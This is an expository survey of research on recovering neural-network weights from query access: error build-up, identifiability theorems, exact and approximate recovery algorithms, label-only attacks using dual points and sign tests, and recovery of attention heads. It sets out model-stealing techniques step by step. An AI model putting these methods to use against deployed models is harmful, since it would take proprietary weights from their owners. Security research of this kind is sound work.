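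### What numerical error does

With perfect arithmetic, the network's depth would not make the recovered weights less precise. In practice, rounding affects every step, and errors in earlier layers carry over to later ones.

Errors first arise when the attacker locates critical points. In the worked example, the slope changes from 6 to 5 at x₁ = 2. If the attacker measures the second slope at x₁ = 4 as 5.01, the two lines cross at 1.98, an error of 0.02. If the slope had changed only from 6 to 5.9, the same 0.01 error in the second slope would have moved the crossing to 1.78, an error of 0.22. Liu and colleagues therefore use only critical points with a sharp bend when they refine the weights.

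To measure the bend, the attacker must subtract nearly equal outputs. Carlini and colleagues made this more stable by stepping the same distance d to both sides of the critical point x and computing f(x + d) + f(x − d) − 2f(x). This permits much larger steps, but the attacker can't tell from steps along single inputs whether two of the neuron's weights have the same sign. For the first neuron in the example, unit steps give 6 along x₁ and 3 along x₂. A unit step along both at once would give 9 if the weights had the same sign, but it gives 3, so their signs are opposite.

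Even so, their first-layer weights were accurate only to about 10^−6. The attacker uses these weights to calculate the second layer's inputs, and the error there grew to about 10^−4, which can be enough to make the third layer unrecoverable. They therefore refined each layer before moving on to the next. They calculated where a neuron's critical points should be, searched nearby for the actual ones, and solved for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10^−5 to 3 × 10^−11 or better.

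*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* reports that, on digit-recognition networks, this refinement could take 33 times as long as finding the signatures. Liu and colleagues made it much faster by collecting many critical points at the start and reusing them for the refinement.

Solving for a signature can magnify errors further. Each recovered neuron has an arbitrary scale, and in one layer these scales ranged from 0.56 to 162. Making the scales similar before solving made the weights about ten times more precise and raised the share of critical points that could be merged from 88.9% to 96.2%.

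*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound for a related method. The sine of the angle between the recovered and true weight vectors is at most 2ε/δ, where ε is the total error in the equations and δ measures how far the equations are from leaving a second direction possible. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the recovered direction could be off by about 12 degrees. Even accurate measurements can therefore give a poor signature if the equations are nearly redundant.

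Errors also make the signs harder to determine. A neuron that is off should have a coefficient of exactly zero, but rounding makes it slightly nonzero, so the attacker has to choose a cut-off below which coefficients count as zero. Choosing it gets harder with depth, and a single wrong sign usually ruins the recovery of the next layer.

These errors limited the attack on the MNIST network with 16 neurons per layer. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct earlier layers, they recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every layer from the fourth to the eighth. In the complete attack, they had to stop at the seventh layer because they found only 12 of its 16 signatures, too imprecisely to determine the signs. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by using all of a network's outputs together instead of a single number.

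### Combining extraction with training

An attacker who recovers only some of the neurons can fill in the rest by distillation, training a copy on the target's outputs. In October 2026 Biswas and colleagues combined neuron recovery with distillation. Their attack recovers the directions of as many neurons as possible, searches for signs that make the copy agree with the target, and then trains the remaining weights with the recovered ones fixed.

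Their method is meant for an attacker who sees only the winning label, but in their experiments the program also read the target's gradients, the outputs of its hidden neurons and its true weights. For example, when attacking a deeper layer, it used the true weights of the earlier layers, which avoids the build-up of errors that stopped Liu and colleagues. On one small network, it accepted 142 of 256 neurons, but only 24 when it could no longer read how close the top two classes' scores were.

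Biswas and colleagues also tested leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply a negative sum by a small constant instead of replacing it with zero. Unlike ordinary ReLUs, these neurons never block a change completely, so they don't reduce the number of independent directions. In the deepest layer of their largest artificial network, the program accepted between 51 and 57 leaky neurons and no ordinary ones. But it selected the leaky neurons by comparing candidates with the true weights, which an outsider could not do.

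The finished copies agreed with the target on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs for the two smallest artificial networks, but on only 56% and 58% for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Even the high scores do not show that the method recovered the weights.

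## Which ReLU networks are proved recoverable?

Experiments show that attackers can recover some trained networks, but success on one network does not guarantee success on another. A general guarantee requires proving that only one set of weights gives the function, apart from reordering and rescaling neurons, and that an algorithm can compute those weights from a reasonable number of queries. Either property can hold without the other. For example, the outputs of a pseudorandom function determine its key, but no efficient algorithm can find the key from them. Conversely, a network may be easy to copy even though many different sets of weights give the same function.

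### Weights that no query can determine

Fefferman's theorem gives conditions under which the function a tanh network computes determines its weights. ReLU networks are more complicated, because some of their neurons never switch between active and inactive, and others switch only where the change can't be observed in the output.

Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer reads two first-layer outputs, a and b, which are never negative. If its weights and bias are all positive, it is always on, and its bias can change without affecting the function:

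ReLU(2a + b + 1) = ReLU(2a + b + 3) − 2.

The network's final bias can supply the −2, so no query can determine this neuron's bias. The neuron may still be necessary, because it passes 2a + b to the output. If two neurons are always on, one can also replace the first with a mixture of both and adjust the output weights to compensate. Grillo and Montúfar used such a pair to build their non-identifiable networks that have no superfluous neurons. Their construction needs at least two hidden layers, two outputs and four neurons in the last hidden layer.

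A later layer can also conceal where an earlier neuron switches. These three expressions are equal for all x₁ and x₂:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂) − 0.5)

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1)

At (3, 1), for example, all three expressions give 1, and at (3, −1) all three give 2. In the first expression, the inner neuron ReLU(x₁) switches on at x₁ = 0, but the outer neuron is off until x₁ exceeds 1. The switch at 0 never affects the output, so the second expression can move it to 0.5. The third expression also changes the direction of the boundary, which is possible only if the second layer has a single neuron.

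Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that nothing else can go wrong in a large class of networks with two hidden layers. The first layer must have at least two neurons and no more neurons than the network has inputs, and the weights must be in general position. Such a network is non-identifiable exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

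- Some second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is never on.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always on.
- Every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, negative weights from all the others, and a negative bias. This is the case of the concealed switch.

An owner can therefore test for identifiability by checking the signs in the second layer. This works because a first layer within the width limit can produce every combination of non-negative outputs. A wider first layer produces only some combinations, so signs alone no longer determine whether a second-layer neuron ever switches. Gegenfurtner and colleagues have a partial result for that case. If some second-layer neuron is on at some point of a first-layer neuron's boundary, then every network in general position with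 the same shape and the same function has that boundary too.

Checking each pair of consecutive layers is not enough to show that a deeper network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks with three hidden layers in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not. The first layer limits the values that reach later layers, so a neuron that would switch between active and inactive on other inputs may never do so on the inputs it receives.

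### Regions of identifiable weights

*Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves that, for architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output, reordering and rescaling are the only transformations of the weights that preserve the network's function whatever the weights are. Some individual networks have further symmetries, as the examples above do.

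Grillo and Montúfar reduced the condition on widths to requiring that the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. Their proof uses points where the boundaries of two neurons from different layers cross. Only the later neuron's boundary bends there, so the function determines which neuron comes first. They construct networks in which each neuron's boundary visibly crosses the boundary of every neuron in the next layer. These crossings determine each neuron's layer, and the slopes on either side then give the weights. To keep the crossings visible, they ensure that every layer has at least one active neuron at each input in the region. These properties persist under sufficiently small changes to the weights, so a whole region of weight space is identifiable. For a similar reason, no shallower network in general position can compute these functions, however wide it is.

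According to Grillo and Montúfar, Rolnick and Kording's earlier argument shows only that a network is unique among those that satisfy the same geometric conditions, and Phuong and Lampert's shows only that it is unique among networks in general position. An attacker who finds a network that computes the same function could therefore still have the wrong weights if the owner's network falls outside the class. This can happen with the function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)), which bends along three rays that meet at (1, 0). Grillo and Montúfar give three networks that compute it, and the first layer produces a different ray in each. By contrast, the region they found contains only weights that are unique among all weights for the architecture.

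An attacker usually searches only part of the input space, so it also matters whether matching a network's outputs there is enough to determine its weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) shows that two networks that agree on a given region must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling, if both satisfy certain conditions.

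The identifiable region also determines how many numbers an attacker can hope to recover. For example, a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output has 10 × 20 + 20 = 220 weights and biases in the first hidden layer, 20 × 20 + 20 = 420 in the second and 20 + 1 = 21 in the output layer, for a total of 661 parameters. Each of the 40 hidden neurons has one arbitrary scale, which leaves 621 numbers. Reordering neurons does not reduce this count, because it gives no continuous freedom. The theorem of Grillo and Montúfar implies that the function can vary in 621 independent ways.

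That figure is a maximum. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) showed that the number of independent ways the function can change depends on the weights. If one second-layer neuron in the example is always off, the network computes the same function as one with 19 neurons in that layer, and the maximum falls to 600.

Nor does the theorem show that most networks are identifiable, despite the title *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. It shows that most architectures have some identifiable weights. The region could be a minute part of weight space, and Grillo and Montúfar list its size as an open question. For two hidden layers of widths n₁ and n₂, with n₁ no larger than the number of inputs, Gegenfurtner and colleagues answer it. The identifiable share is at least

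1 − n₂ · 2^(−n₁) − n₁ · 2^(−n₁n₂).

With 20 neurons in each layer, this is more than 99.998%. With two neurons in each, the bound is only 37.5%, but we can count the exact share. The second layer has four weights and two biases, so there are 64 sign patterns, and 34 of them (about 53%) avoid all three conditions. These percentages assume that all sign patterns are equally likely, which may not be true after training. They also do not apply to the network with ten inputs, because its first layer is wider than its input.

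### Algorithms for one hidden layer

Even when a network's weights are identifiable, an attacker still needs a way to compute them. According to Daniely and Granot's *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021), Smitha Milli and colleagues gave an algorithm in 2019 that exactly recovers networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

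If the weight vectors are linearly independent, different sets of active neurons give different gradients, so an attacker searching along a line can detect every change in which neurons are active. The attacker can also find the signs by changing one neuron's weighted sum at a time. But a network with more neurons than inputs cannot have linearly independent weight vectors.

Without some assumption, even three neurons can make exact recovery infeasible. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, give this network with a single input:

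ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ).

A ReLU network can be zero everywhere except between a and a + δ, where it forms a triangular bump of height δ/2. A binary search compares slopes to decide which half of an interval to keep, but the slope is zero on both sides of the bump, so the attacker can only try points until one hits it. This takes on the order of 1/δ queries. If δ is 2^−100, no attacker could make enough queries, although the weights can be written in a few hundred bits.

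However, such a narrow bump hardly affects the average error. Chen, Klivans and Meka therefore aimed for approximate learning on Gaussian inputs, and proved it possible for every network with one hidden layer. The time and number of queries are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and the inverse of the permitted error.

The main step in the proof deals with critical points that lie very close together on a random line, which tends to happen only if the neurons' boundaries nearly coincide. A cluster of these neurons may produce complicated behaviour in a thin slice of the input space, but two neurons or a single linear function can replace the cluster with little average error. The algorithm therefore does not try to find every critical point. It divides a random line into short intervals of equal length, measures the gradient in the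 middle of each, and uses the differences between these gradients as candidate neurons. Linear regression then finds a combination of candidates that fits the target.

Daniely and Granot exactly recovered networks with any number of neurons by assuming general position instead of independence. Their algorithm searches along one coordinate axis, which crosses every neuron's boundary exactly once. At each crossing, the change in gradient gives the neuron's weights up to sign. The direction of the bend gives the sign of the output weight, since a neuron with a positive output weight bends the function upwards.

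That leaves the question of which side each neuron is on, which forced earlier attacks on wide layers to try every combination. The algorithm does not answer it. It guesses, and repairs wrong guesses with a linear term. Take the network from the worked attack,

3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2).

If the attacker reverses the first neuron, its contribution becomes 3·ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ − 1), which differs from the correct one by 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3. However many neurons are reversed, the total difference is a single linear function. The attacker can find this function by subtracting the recovered neurons' contributions from the network's outputs, using one more query than there are input variables. Adding it to the recovered neurons gives a network that matches the target at every input, though it may contain reversed neurons and an extra linear term that the owner's network lacks. To get the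 owner's weights, the attacker would still have to work out which reversals account for that term. This takes only linear algebra if the weight vectors are linearly independent, but it becomes a search over combinations of reversals if there are many more neurons than input variables.

The number of queries is proportional to the number of input weights, plus a search cost for each neuron. The search cost grows only logarithmically as the network approaches a coincidence. The bump example is consistent with this because the bump is itself a coincidence, with exactly equal slopes on its two sides. If the 2 in front of x were 2.000001, the slope on the far right would be −0.000001 instead of zero, and a binary search could detect that the slope changes somewhere in between.

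Daniely and Granot prove that adding random noise of at most 2^−d to each weight, where d is the number of inputs, almost always removes all such coincidences well enough for the reconstruction to work. But for an image with 784 pixels, the slopes on the two sides might then differ by only about 2^−784. The theorem assumes exact answers, and an interface that returns 64-bit numbers would round such a difference away. Daniely and Granot acknowledge that limited precision may prevent the reconstruction in practice.

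### Two or more hidden layers

Daniely and Granot also proved exact recovery in polynomial time for a class of networks with two hidden layers, which they call depth-three networks. Besides general position, they assume that the first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, and that a small change in any first-layer output always changes the final output. The second assumption, which rules out concealed switches, holds for most choices of weights if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

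The algorithm again starts with the critical points on one axis, but these now come from both layers. For each point, the attacker computes the flat piece of boundary through it and extends that piece to a plane across the input space. Only a first-layer neuron has critical points everywhere on its plane, because second-layer boundaries bend. The attacker picks a random point on the plane beyond each of the other boundaries and checks whether the slope still changes there. A single point where the slope does not change shows that the neuron is not in the first layer.

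Once the first layer's boundaries are known, the attacker again finds the signs by changing one neuron's sum at a time. Because the layer is no wider than the input, the attacker can also solve linear equations to find an input that makes the first layer output any chosen non-negative values. The rest of the network has one hidden layer, which the attacker recovers with a version of the previous algorithm that uses only non-negative inputs.

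The same step does not extend directly to a third hidden layer. An attacker can choose the second layer's outputs freely only if that layer is no wider than the first, but the output has been proved to respond to every first-layer neuron for a second layer 3.5 times as wide as the first. Practical attacks on deeper networks get around this obstacle, but the evidence that they work is mainly experimental.

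Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries*, proved a guarantee for networks of any depth, but only for approximate learning on Gaussian inputs. A network whose first layer has k neurons depends on its input only through k weighted sums, so its gradient at any input is a combination of the same k weight vectors. The learner estimates gradients at many random inputs by querying nearby points, finds the few directions in which the function varies most, and fits a polynomial in those directions. It returns this polynomial instead of a network, so it recovers no weights.

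For ℓ layers of width S and error ε, the method's running time is polynomial in the number of inputs but exponential in some power of ℓS/ε. This is efficient for a network of fixed size with very many inputs, but ℓS/ε is already 400 for two layers of 20 neurons and ε = 0.1. The cryptographic hardness results also suggest that the running time should grow exponentially with network size. But the method tolerates arbitrary errors in the answers, and it fits those answers about as well as the best network of the given size.

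Errors can make even a single neuron take many queries to find. Suppose a neuron is on for only a fraction p of Gaussian inputs. In *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) give an efficient learner that needs about 1/p queries to find where the neuron is on, plus a number roughly proportional to the input dimension. They also prove that no learner can use far fewer queries if some answers may be wrong, even when the errors are very small on average.

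An attacker who gets exact answers can avoid the search by querying far from the origin, where the neuron is on in about half of all directions. But Gaussian inputs almost never fall that far out, so all the answers there could be wrong without noticeably raising the average error. An exact-recovery method that depends on these distant inputs therefore needs correct answers to queries that no ordinary user would submit.

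### Networks that resist exact recovery

Some networks with two hidden layers need exponentially many queries for exact recovery, whatever the attacker's computing power. This is the point of the networks by Jagielski and colleagues that are 3k neurons wide and return zero almost everywhere. Bumps give a simple example of the same kind. Choose k secret whole numbers s₁, …, s_k between 0 and 255, and give each input its own bump:

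Bᵢ(x) = ReLU(x − sᵢ + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − sᵢ) + ReLU(x − sᵢ − 1).

This is 1 at sᵢ and falls to 0 at a distance of 1 on either side. The network adds the bumps and applies one more neuron:

f(x) = ReLU(B₁(x₁) + … + B_k(x_k) − (k − 1)).

The output is positive only if the distances |xᵢ − sᵢ| add up to less than 1. Real-number queries hardly help here, because every bump returns to zero on both sides. They made the four-bit neuron's secret easy to find because that neuron stays on however far the input moves in the right direction. A query halfway between two neighbouring secrets tests both at once, and no query can test more than two. With k = 16, the network has 49 hidden neurons and 2^128 possible secrets, so the attacker may need about 2^127 queries to get a positive output.

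Daniely and Granot's theorem does not apply to this network because the network breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. The three neurons of each bump have parallel weight vectors, and at almost every input a small change in the first layer does not affect the output.

An attacker who had a correct copy would also have difficulty confirming that it was correct, because checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, as Jagielski and colleagues proved. The Daniely–Vardi lift helps explain why. A network can evaluate a logical formula on bits, and the lift extends this network to real inputs so that its output is positive somewhere exactly when some choice of bits satisfies the formula. Checking whether the extended network is equivalent to one that always returns zero would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

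Suitable assumptions exclude the hard cases, as they do for recovery. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time test of whether two networks compute the same function, for networks with two hidden layers in general position and a first layer no wider than the input. The test relies on their description of all the weights that give the same function. They expect the problem to become much harder if the first layer is wider than the input, since the number of combinations of active neurons to compare may then grow exponentially. The test also needs both networks' weights, while an attacker has only the copy's weights and the target's answers. If nothing is known about the target's weights, no number of matching answers can rule out that the two networks differ in a narrow bump between the queried points.

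## Is recovery still fast for deep networks that return only a label?

Many classifiers return only the winning class. With ten classes, such an answer carries at most 3.3 bits, and it usually stays the same when the input changes slightly, so an attacker can't measure slopes from it. Researchers who attacked numerical outputs therefore suggested returning only labels as a defence. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack on such interfaces. The attack needed polynomially many queries but exponential time, because it tried every combination of the neurons' signs. It handled only two classes, and its experiments used networks with at most four hidden neurons. Later in 2024, Carlini and colleagues published a label-only attack that they described as polynomial in both queries and time.

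### What the border between two classes reveals

A label changes only at the border between two classes, where the two highest scores are equal. An attacker can find a point on this border by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them. The border is flat wherever no neuron switches, because the scores are linear there, and it bends where it crosses a neuron's boundary. Carlini and colleagues call a point on such a bend a dual point, because it lies on both a class border and a neuron's boundary.

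Suppose a network with three inputs answers "dog" if

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₃) + 1

is positive, and "car" otherwise. The attacker wants the weights of the first neuron, (1, 2, 0). Where x₂ is negative, the border is the plane x₃ = 1 if this neuron is off and the plane x₃ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 if it is on. The gradients of g on the two sides are (0, 0, −1) and (1, 2, −1). With numerical outputs, the attacker could subtract one from the other and get (1, 2, 0). The labels reveal only the direction perpendicular to each plane, called its normal. The lengths of the gradients remain unknown, so the attacker can't subtract them.

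However, the two planes meet in a straight crease, which lies inside the neuron's boundary. The crease runs in the direction (2, −1, 0), which is perpendicular to both normals. Many planes contain this crease, so the attacker needs a second crease to identify the boundary. Where x₂ is positive, the border has different slopes, and the crease runs in the direction (2, −1, −1). The boundary's normal must be perpendicular to both creases, so it is a multiple of (1, 2, 0). The position of either crease then gives the bias. The attacker can also check that the creases belong to the same neuron, since creases from two different neurons would almost never lie in a common plane.

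An attacker cannot recover some weights, however many labels they collect. Biswas and colleagues point out that the labels stay the same if the owner multiplies all the class scores by the same positive number or adds the same function of the last hidden layer to each score. Exact recovery from labels can therefore only mean recovering a network that gives the same label on every input, not necessarily the same scores. The attacker also cannot detect a neuron that never affects the shape of a class border.

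### The attack step by step

The attack makes the same assumptions as the attacks on numerical outputs, except that the attacker sees only labels. It proceeds as follows:

1. Find a point on a class border, then another one nearby. The line through them runs along the border.
2. Follow the line until it leaves the border. The border has bent there, so this is a dual point.
3. Measure the border's normal on both sides of the bend, using a binary search for each input coordinate. The two normals determine the crease.
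4. After collecting many creases, group those that lie in the same neuron's boundary. Each group gives one neuron's signature, its weights up to an unknown scale and sign.
5. Find the signs, use the recovered layer to compute the next layer's inputs, and repeat the grouping there.

In deeper layers, the attacker needs more creases per neuron, because a crease doesn't reveal the weights from earlier neurons that are off there. If every neuron is on about half the time, the number of creases needed per neuron grows with the logarithm of the layer's width.

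To find a neuron's sign, the attacker walks along the border away from the crease in each direction and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a neuron in a later layer. As in the neuron wiggle, the target neuron adds to the changes only on the side where it is on. Later neurons therefore tend to change faster on that side, by a factor of about 1.2 on average in the experiments, so one of them usually switches sooner there. The attacker again takes a vote over many points. If 55% of the comparisons indicate the correct side, about 1,000 are needed for 99% confidence.

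Carlini and colleagues tested this on a network with 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 64 neurons, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They recovered the signatures in about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, usually to at least 18 bits of precision, and all 832 signs in about 8.5 hours. A few thousand dual points were enough for the early layers, but later layers could require millions.

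This experiment did not run the whole attack from labels alone. The program computed the border's normals from the network's own weights, used the true weights of all earlier layers, and left out the time needed to group the dual points. Carlini and colleagues later added a complete label-only attack on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. But *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) points out that this network was untrained. Its designers gave it orthogonal weights and adjusted the biases so that each neuron was on for about half of the inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

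### Neurons that almost never switch

A neuron that stays in the same state on every input the attacker tries produces no bends, so the attack can't find its weights. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo argue that deep networks contain such neurons, and that the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time therefore fails for these networks. They call a neuron persistent if it is off with probability at most ε on random inputs, and dead if it is on with probability at most ε. An attacker who can try N inputs will probably never see such a neuron change state if ε is well below 1/N.

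To see how common these neurons are, the researchers trained networks with 19 hidden layers of 256 neurons each, five on MNIST digits and five on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The networks correctly classified 94.7% of test images for MNIST and 84.8% for Fashion-MNIST. Using random Gaussian inputs, the researchers found the neuron in each layer that was most rarely on and the one that was most rarely off. The probability of the first being on and the probability of the second being off both fell exponentially with depth. An untrained network with random weights showed the same trend.

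They also collected a million dual points with the method of Carlini and colleagues. In each layer, the number of dual points found for a neuron was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs for which the neuron is on. This value is 0.5 for a neuron that is on half the time, but about 0.000002 for one that is off for one input in a million. The attacker would find about one dual point for the second neuron for every 250,000 found for the first.

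Missing a dead neuron does little harm because its output is almost always zero, but an attacker who misses a persistent neuron gets wrong weights in the next layer. Suppose a neuron in that layer has the weighted sum u + 2v + p − 4, where the attacker can compute u and v but doesn't know about the persistent neuron's output p. If p equals u + 3 in some region, the neuron's boundary there is 2u + 2v − 1 = 0, so the attacker finds equal weights for u and v, although the true ones are 1 and 2. In another region p may depend on u and v differently, which would give the attacker a different set of wrong weights.

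The researchers measured this effect by leaving out one persistent neuron in the ninth hidden layer and recovering neurons in the tenth. They defined the error as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the true and recovered weights. Using more dual points reduced the error at first, but it then levelled off. The remaining error shrank as the width d grew, at a rate between 1/d and 1/d^1.5. An error of 1/256 would be an angle of about 5 degrees. The attack would then have to use these weights to compute the inputs of every later layer.

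Carlini and colleagues had needed many dual points because some neurons in their network were rarely on, but they considered persistent neurons rare. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found none in their network with eight hidden layers. These observations are compatible with the objection, because the problem grows with depth. The attack takes polynomial time if every neuron switches reasonably often. The evidence that it takes longer in deeper networks is a measurement on random inputs, but it doesn't prove that every search method must take exponential time. However, the attack relies on random starting points to find a neuron's first dual point, so its running time grows exponentially with depth in networks like these.

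### Recovering persistent neurons from the next layer

The same paper proposes a repair called cross-layer extraction. As long as a persistent neuron stays on, its ReLU has no effect, so the next layer receives a plain weighted sum. Suppose a and b are outputs of a layer the attacker already knows. The following layer contains a persistent neuron p = 2a + b + 1 and an ordinary neuron c = ReLU(a − b). A neuron in the layer after that computes

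ReLU(c + 3p − 20) = ReLU(c + 6a + 3b − 17).

The attacker treats this last neuron as if a, b and c were its direct inputs. From its dual points, the attacker recovers weights of 6 and 3 for a and b, which are the persistent neuron's weights, 2 and 1, multiplied by 3. The persistent neuron's bias has merged into the −17, and the attacker doesn't need to separate it. The copy contains a neuron without a ReLU.

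If a layer has several persistent neurons, say k, each neuron in the next layer reveals only one mixture of their weights, but k suitable neurons there give k independent mixtures. The attacker can use these mixtures in place of the original weights and undo the mixing in the next layer.

Grouping the dual points becomes harder because a, b and c are not independent. Near any one dual point, c is either 0 or a − b, so the usual test wrongly accepts every pair of points. The new test compares several points at once. In networks trained on MNIST, three points were enough for widths of 128 and 256, and four for a width of 64. The method found the correct number of persistent neurons in the fourth layer of each network (1, 2 and 13 for widths of 64, 128 and 256), and the space of weights it recovered differed from the true one by an angle of about 10^−8. The researchers still describe the attack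 as theoretical because it assumes the attacker can locate dual points without numerical error.

If there are n persistent and m dead neurons, the copy agrees with the original with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. For example, with 13 persistent neurons, no dead ones and ε = 10^−6, the two disagree on at most 0.0013% of random inputs.

This counts as exact recovery only if no input can switch the persistent neurons off. In that case, if the rest of the recovery is correct, the copy gives the right label everywhere, and no attacker could do better because the original weights of these neurons are not identifiable. But if some rare input turns one off, the original neuron outputs zero while its replacement passes on a negative number, so the labels may differ. The copy is then an extremely good approximation for the chosen input distribution but not an exact recovery, and someone who knows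 the owner's weights might be able to construct an input that exposes the difference. The repair therefore addresses the objection by making the goal easier. It leaves open whether polynomial-time exact recovery is possible when neurons switch only very rarely.

### Cheaper grouping and better signs

In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sped up one step, the grouping of dual points. One of their methods calculates an approximate weight vector from each dual point and groups the points whose vectors are nearly parallel. Grouping 2,000 points took about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the original method. For a network with the same layer sizes as the one Carlini and colleagues attacked, Chen and colleagues estimate that the original method would have taken about 94 years to process 100,000 dual points for the first layer,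 while theirs took 6.4 hours. Their method also recovered the signatures of 238 of the 256 neurons in the second layer, though the program read the network's gradients to find the dual points.

They used only labels to recover signatures from a smaller network, with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. The second layer took 4.2 hours and 1.8 billion queries. In the third layer, they recovered 26 of the 64 signatures using 4.9 billion queries. Their methods make better use of dual points but don't help find dual points for a neuron that never switches.

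Recovering the neurons' signs was a second obstacle to polynomial time. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Normal Alignment*, tried the border-walking method on a network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. The individual votes on a sign were right only 52% to 57% of the time, and some wrong signs won by margins as clear as those of correct ones. Even combined with a method based on linear equations, border-walking left 43 of the 512 signs wrong, and correcting them by trial and error could have taken 2^52 attempts.

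Tang and colleagues instead compare the border's two normals at each dual point. In the example with three inputs, the neuron's weights are (1, 2, 0), and the normals at the first crease are (0, 0, −1) on the off side and (1, 2, −1) on the on side. Only the on-side normal includes the neuron's contribution, so it is closer in direction to the weights. Its cosine with them is 0.91, compared with 0 for the off-side normal. In a larger network, other neurons blur this difference, so a vote is still necessary, but about 70% of the votes are right even in deep layers.

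Combined with linear equations, this method found all 512 signs in about 28 minutes, using an estimated 2.3 billion queries. It also found all 320 signs of an MNIST network with four hidden layers, using about 440 million queries. The attacker must already know the earlier layers and the signatures of the layer under attack. The method removes the exponential search for signs in these networks, but it doesn't address persistent neurons, whose signatures the attacker would not have.

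### A complete attack on trained networks

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues published a similar sign test, which reuses the dual points already collected and so needs no further queries. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it correctly identified 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, using 50 dual points per neuron. A check based on linear algebra corrected the other four. Border-walking correctly identified only 337 signs from the same points.

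With this test they carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. They had to remove a kind of false signature that occurs only in label-only attacks. Many dual points can lie on the same flat piece of class border when seen from a deep layer, so the attack may mistake the border itself for a neuron's boundary. They also used cross-layer extraction to recover the kind of unreachable weights that Liu and colleagues could not.

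The attack was tested on four networks with 784 inputs and 16 neurons per hidden layer, and each copy was compared with its target on 100,000 random Gaussian inputs.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Label queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 98.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 100% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 99.9% |
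| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 99.7% |

The neurons that the attack missed were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The lowest agreement occurred in a network where the attack missed no neurons, so numerical error probably caused the difference. Nearly all the queries went into collecting dual points, each of which took about 265,000 queries. Ito and colleagues collected 20,000 dual points for each network with four hidden layers and 400,000 for each with six. Recovering all the signatures then took between 25 seconds and 66 minutes per network.

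None of the four networks had a persistent neuron, so these results don't show whether the complete attack works on a network that has one. The deepest had six hidden layers, compared with 19 in the networks where the same researchers had measured the exponential decline in switching.

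## Can Transformers and other architectures be recovered exactly?

The attacks in the previous sections target fully connected networks with ReLU neurons. Most large models today are Transformers, which take a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and combine them with an operation called attention. Attention contains no neurons that switch on and off, so an attacker can't search it for critical points. But every token always influences the output, so no part of an attention unit stays hidden the way a switched-off neuron does. This makes a single unit easier to recover than a ReLU layer.

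### One attention head

A single attention unit, called a head, compares every token with the last one and averages the tokens according to the result. For tokens x₁, …, x_N of d numbers each, with last token q, a head with one output number computes

f(X) = α₁(x₁·v) + … + α_N(x_N·v), where αᵢ = exp(xᵢᵀWq) / [exp(x₁ᵀWq) + … + exp(x_NᵀWq)].

The d × d matrix W gives each token a score, and the vector v gives it a value. The softmax function turns the scores into the α's, which are positive weights that add up to 1.

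*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can find W and v exactly with d² + d value queries. If the input is a single token x, its attention weight is 1 whatever W is, so the output is x·v. Querying the d unit vectors therefore gives v.

The learner then submits two tokens, q + u and q. Softmax depends only on the difference between their scores, which is uᵀWq. The first token's weight is therefore σ(uᵀWq), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the sigmoid function, and the output is

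y = q·v + σ(uᵀWq) · (u·v).

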